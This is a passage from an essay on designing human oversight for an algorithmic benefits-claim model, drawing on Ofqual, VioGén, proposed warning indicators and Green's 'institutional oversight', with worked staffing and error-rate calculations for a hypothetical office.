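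**Power to suspend the model.** Individual overrides are a slow remedy when the model itself is at fault. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Someone at the benefits office needs the power to suspend the model, and ought to agree in advance when to use it. For example, if 10% of recommended refusals are normally wrong, between 5% and 15% of a random sample of 150 will usually be wrong by chance. A rule to stop the model at 12% would therefore cause many false alarms, while a threshold of 20% would cause very few.

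The office also has to decide what happens after the model stops. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, mentions that a "safe state" is difficult to define for systems that don't operate in real time. A factory robot can stand still, but if the benefits office stopped processing claims, nobody would be paid. Reviewing all 10,000 claims by hand at twenty minutes each would take about 21 officers. The office might instead pay claimants provisionally and check their claims later, although recovering overpayments could cause hardship.

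The seminar participants describe human oversight as the last layer of protection, one that depends on other safeguards and may involve several people. They also distinguish reviewing individual decisions from watching for patterns such as long-term discrimination. An officer who sees one file at a time can't spot such patterns, so someone else needs access to the combined results. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring the cost and the reviewers' mental workload. Their proposals come from expert discussions, and they report no new experiments.

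### Warning signs

A well-designed node can still deteriorate as staff leave or the workload grows. Yu proposes four indicators that might reveal this early. The table applies them to the benefits office and adds a harmless explanation for each.

| Yu's indicator | What the office would watch for | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay variance | Longer gaps between the first sign of a mistake and the reopening of the file | A seasonal backlog |
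| Metric–reality divergence ratio | Better results against targets, while complaints about wrong facts stay level or rise | The office has advertised its complaints line |
| Interruptibility frequency | Officers almost never override or reopen a decision | The model is very accurate |
| Responsibility diffusion index | More transfers between staff before anyone settles a case | Specialists now handle difficult claims |

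The override rate is the easiest of these to misread, because a careful officer with a good model can override as rarely as a careless one. If officers override 30 of 3,000 recommendations, a rate of 1%, they could have caught all 30 wrong recommendations, or they could have chosen 30 at random and caught about three of 300 wrong ones.

The same uncertainty arises with VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed 95% of its recommendations. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers use their own judgment. To settle this, an auditor would need to know how often the recommendations were wrong and how many of the wrong ones officers changed. The auditor could estimate both from planted cases and random investigations.

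Yu argues that although no single indicator proves that a system is malfunctioning, the indicators together can show whether anyone still has the power to correct it. That seems reasonable, but Yu has not tested the indicators on data or said what values should cause concern. Managers should avoid turning the indicators into targets, because officers who had to override 5% of recommendations could do so by picking claims at random.

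### Justifying the model before using it

So far, the office has been looking for better ways to review a model it has already bought. Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", would require agencies to show first that they should use the model at all. He argues that human oversight policies let them skip this step, and that even perfect reviewers could not fix a system with an unjust purpose.

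The agency would first write a justification. Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was, and Green notes that many critics put police facial recognition in this group. For other uses, the agency would consider how much human discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. An algorithm would count as trustworthy if it had passed rigorous tests and outsiders could examine its code, training data and development.

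| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides all or most cases | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The decisions within one benefits claim may require different amounts of discretion. Checking whether savings exceed a fixed limit takes almost none, so reliable software could do it. Deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a missing payslip takes more, and a model that cannot read the letter about the stay would be of little help. The office might therefore automate the savings check and leave the payslip decision to people.

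If people will work with the algorithm, Green would require evidence that the combination improves decisions. Researchers would test the combination first with members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

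The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. If something went wrong later, the public could ask the agency's leaders why they had adopted the system, and the leaders would find it harder to blame an officer. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, because human oversight cannot fully make up for flaws in the system.

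Green does not measure how much work his proposal would take. The tests themselves might take fairly little. If eight officers each decided 100 old claims at twenty minutes per claim, half of them with the model's help, the work would take about 267 hours, roughly a quarter of the time the full review takes every month.

Delay could do more harm if officers working without the model wrongly refused 400 people a month and the new system would wrongly refuse 300. A six-month approval process would then mean 600 extra wrong refusals. But the office would have to test the system first to know about this advantage. Seeking public approval at a council meeting could also miss people in urgent need of benefits, who may be the least able to attend, so the office would have to seek them out.

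These burdens seem justified when a decision can make people lose their homes. They would be harder to justify for software that only sorts incoming mail, and Green would apply the process only above some level of risk.

### The benefits node redesigned

Before using the model, the redesigned office publishes its reasons for the 0.8 threshold, including the assumption that a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong payment. It also publishes the test results and gets approval from an elected committee. The head of the office answers for all of this.

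When the woman with the hospital letter applies, the software marks the letter as unread. An officer opens the file without seeing the score, reads the letter and enters "pay", giving the hospital stay as the reason for the missing payslip. The screen then shows the score of 0.87 and the recommendation to refuse. The officer keeps her decision, and the record shows what she read and why she disagreed.

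If the woman misses the point of the letter, she receives a refusal that gives the missing payslip as the reason and explains how to appeal. A different officer considers the appeal and can pay the claim. The refusal does not take effect until the deadline for appealing has passed or the appeal is over. Until then, the office has to pay her provisionally so that she can keep up with her rent, and it will lose some money on claimants who turn out to be ineligible.

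The extra work takes nearly eight full-time officers.

| Work | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of recommended refusals | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Second review of a random sample | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Random checks of recommended payments | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Planted cases | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals | 200 | 40 | 133 |
| **Total** | | | **1,253** |

These hours leave out holidays and training, so a real office would need more staff. A separate manager watches the combined results and can suspend the model. Her pay and promotion do not depend on how many claims the office closes, which follows Yu's proposal to keep the power to interrupt decisions separate from performance targets.

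An office that cannot afford eight officers has cheaper options, but its head would have to defend the drawbacks of each. Giving twenty minutes only to files with unread documents would save 720 hours, but officers would miss more of the mistakes in other files. If the law allowed it, automatically refusing the 1,000 claims scored above 0.925 would save 333 hours, but about 40 entitled people a month would have to appeal to get their money. Raising the refusal threshold to 0.9 would save 467 hours, but the office would pay up to 1,190 more ineligible claims each month.
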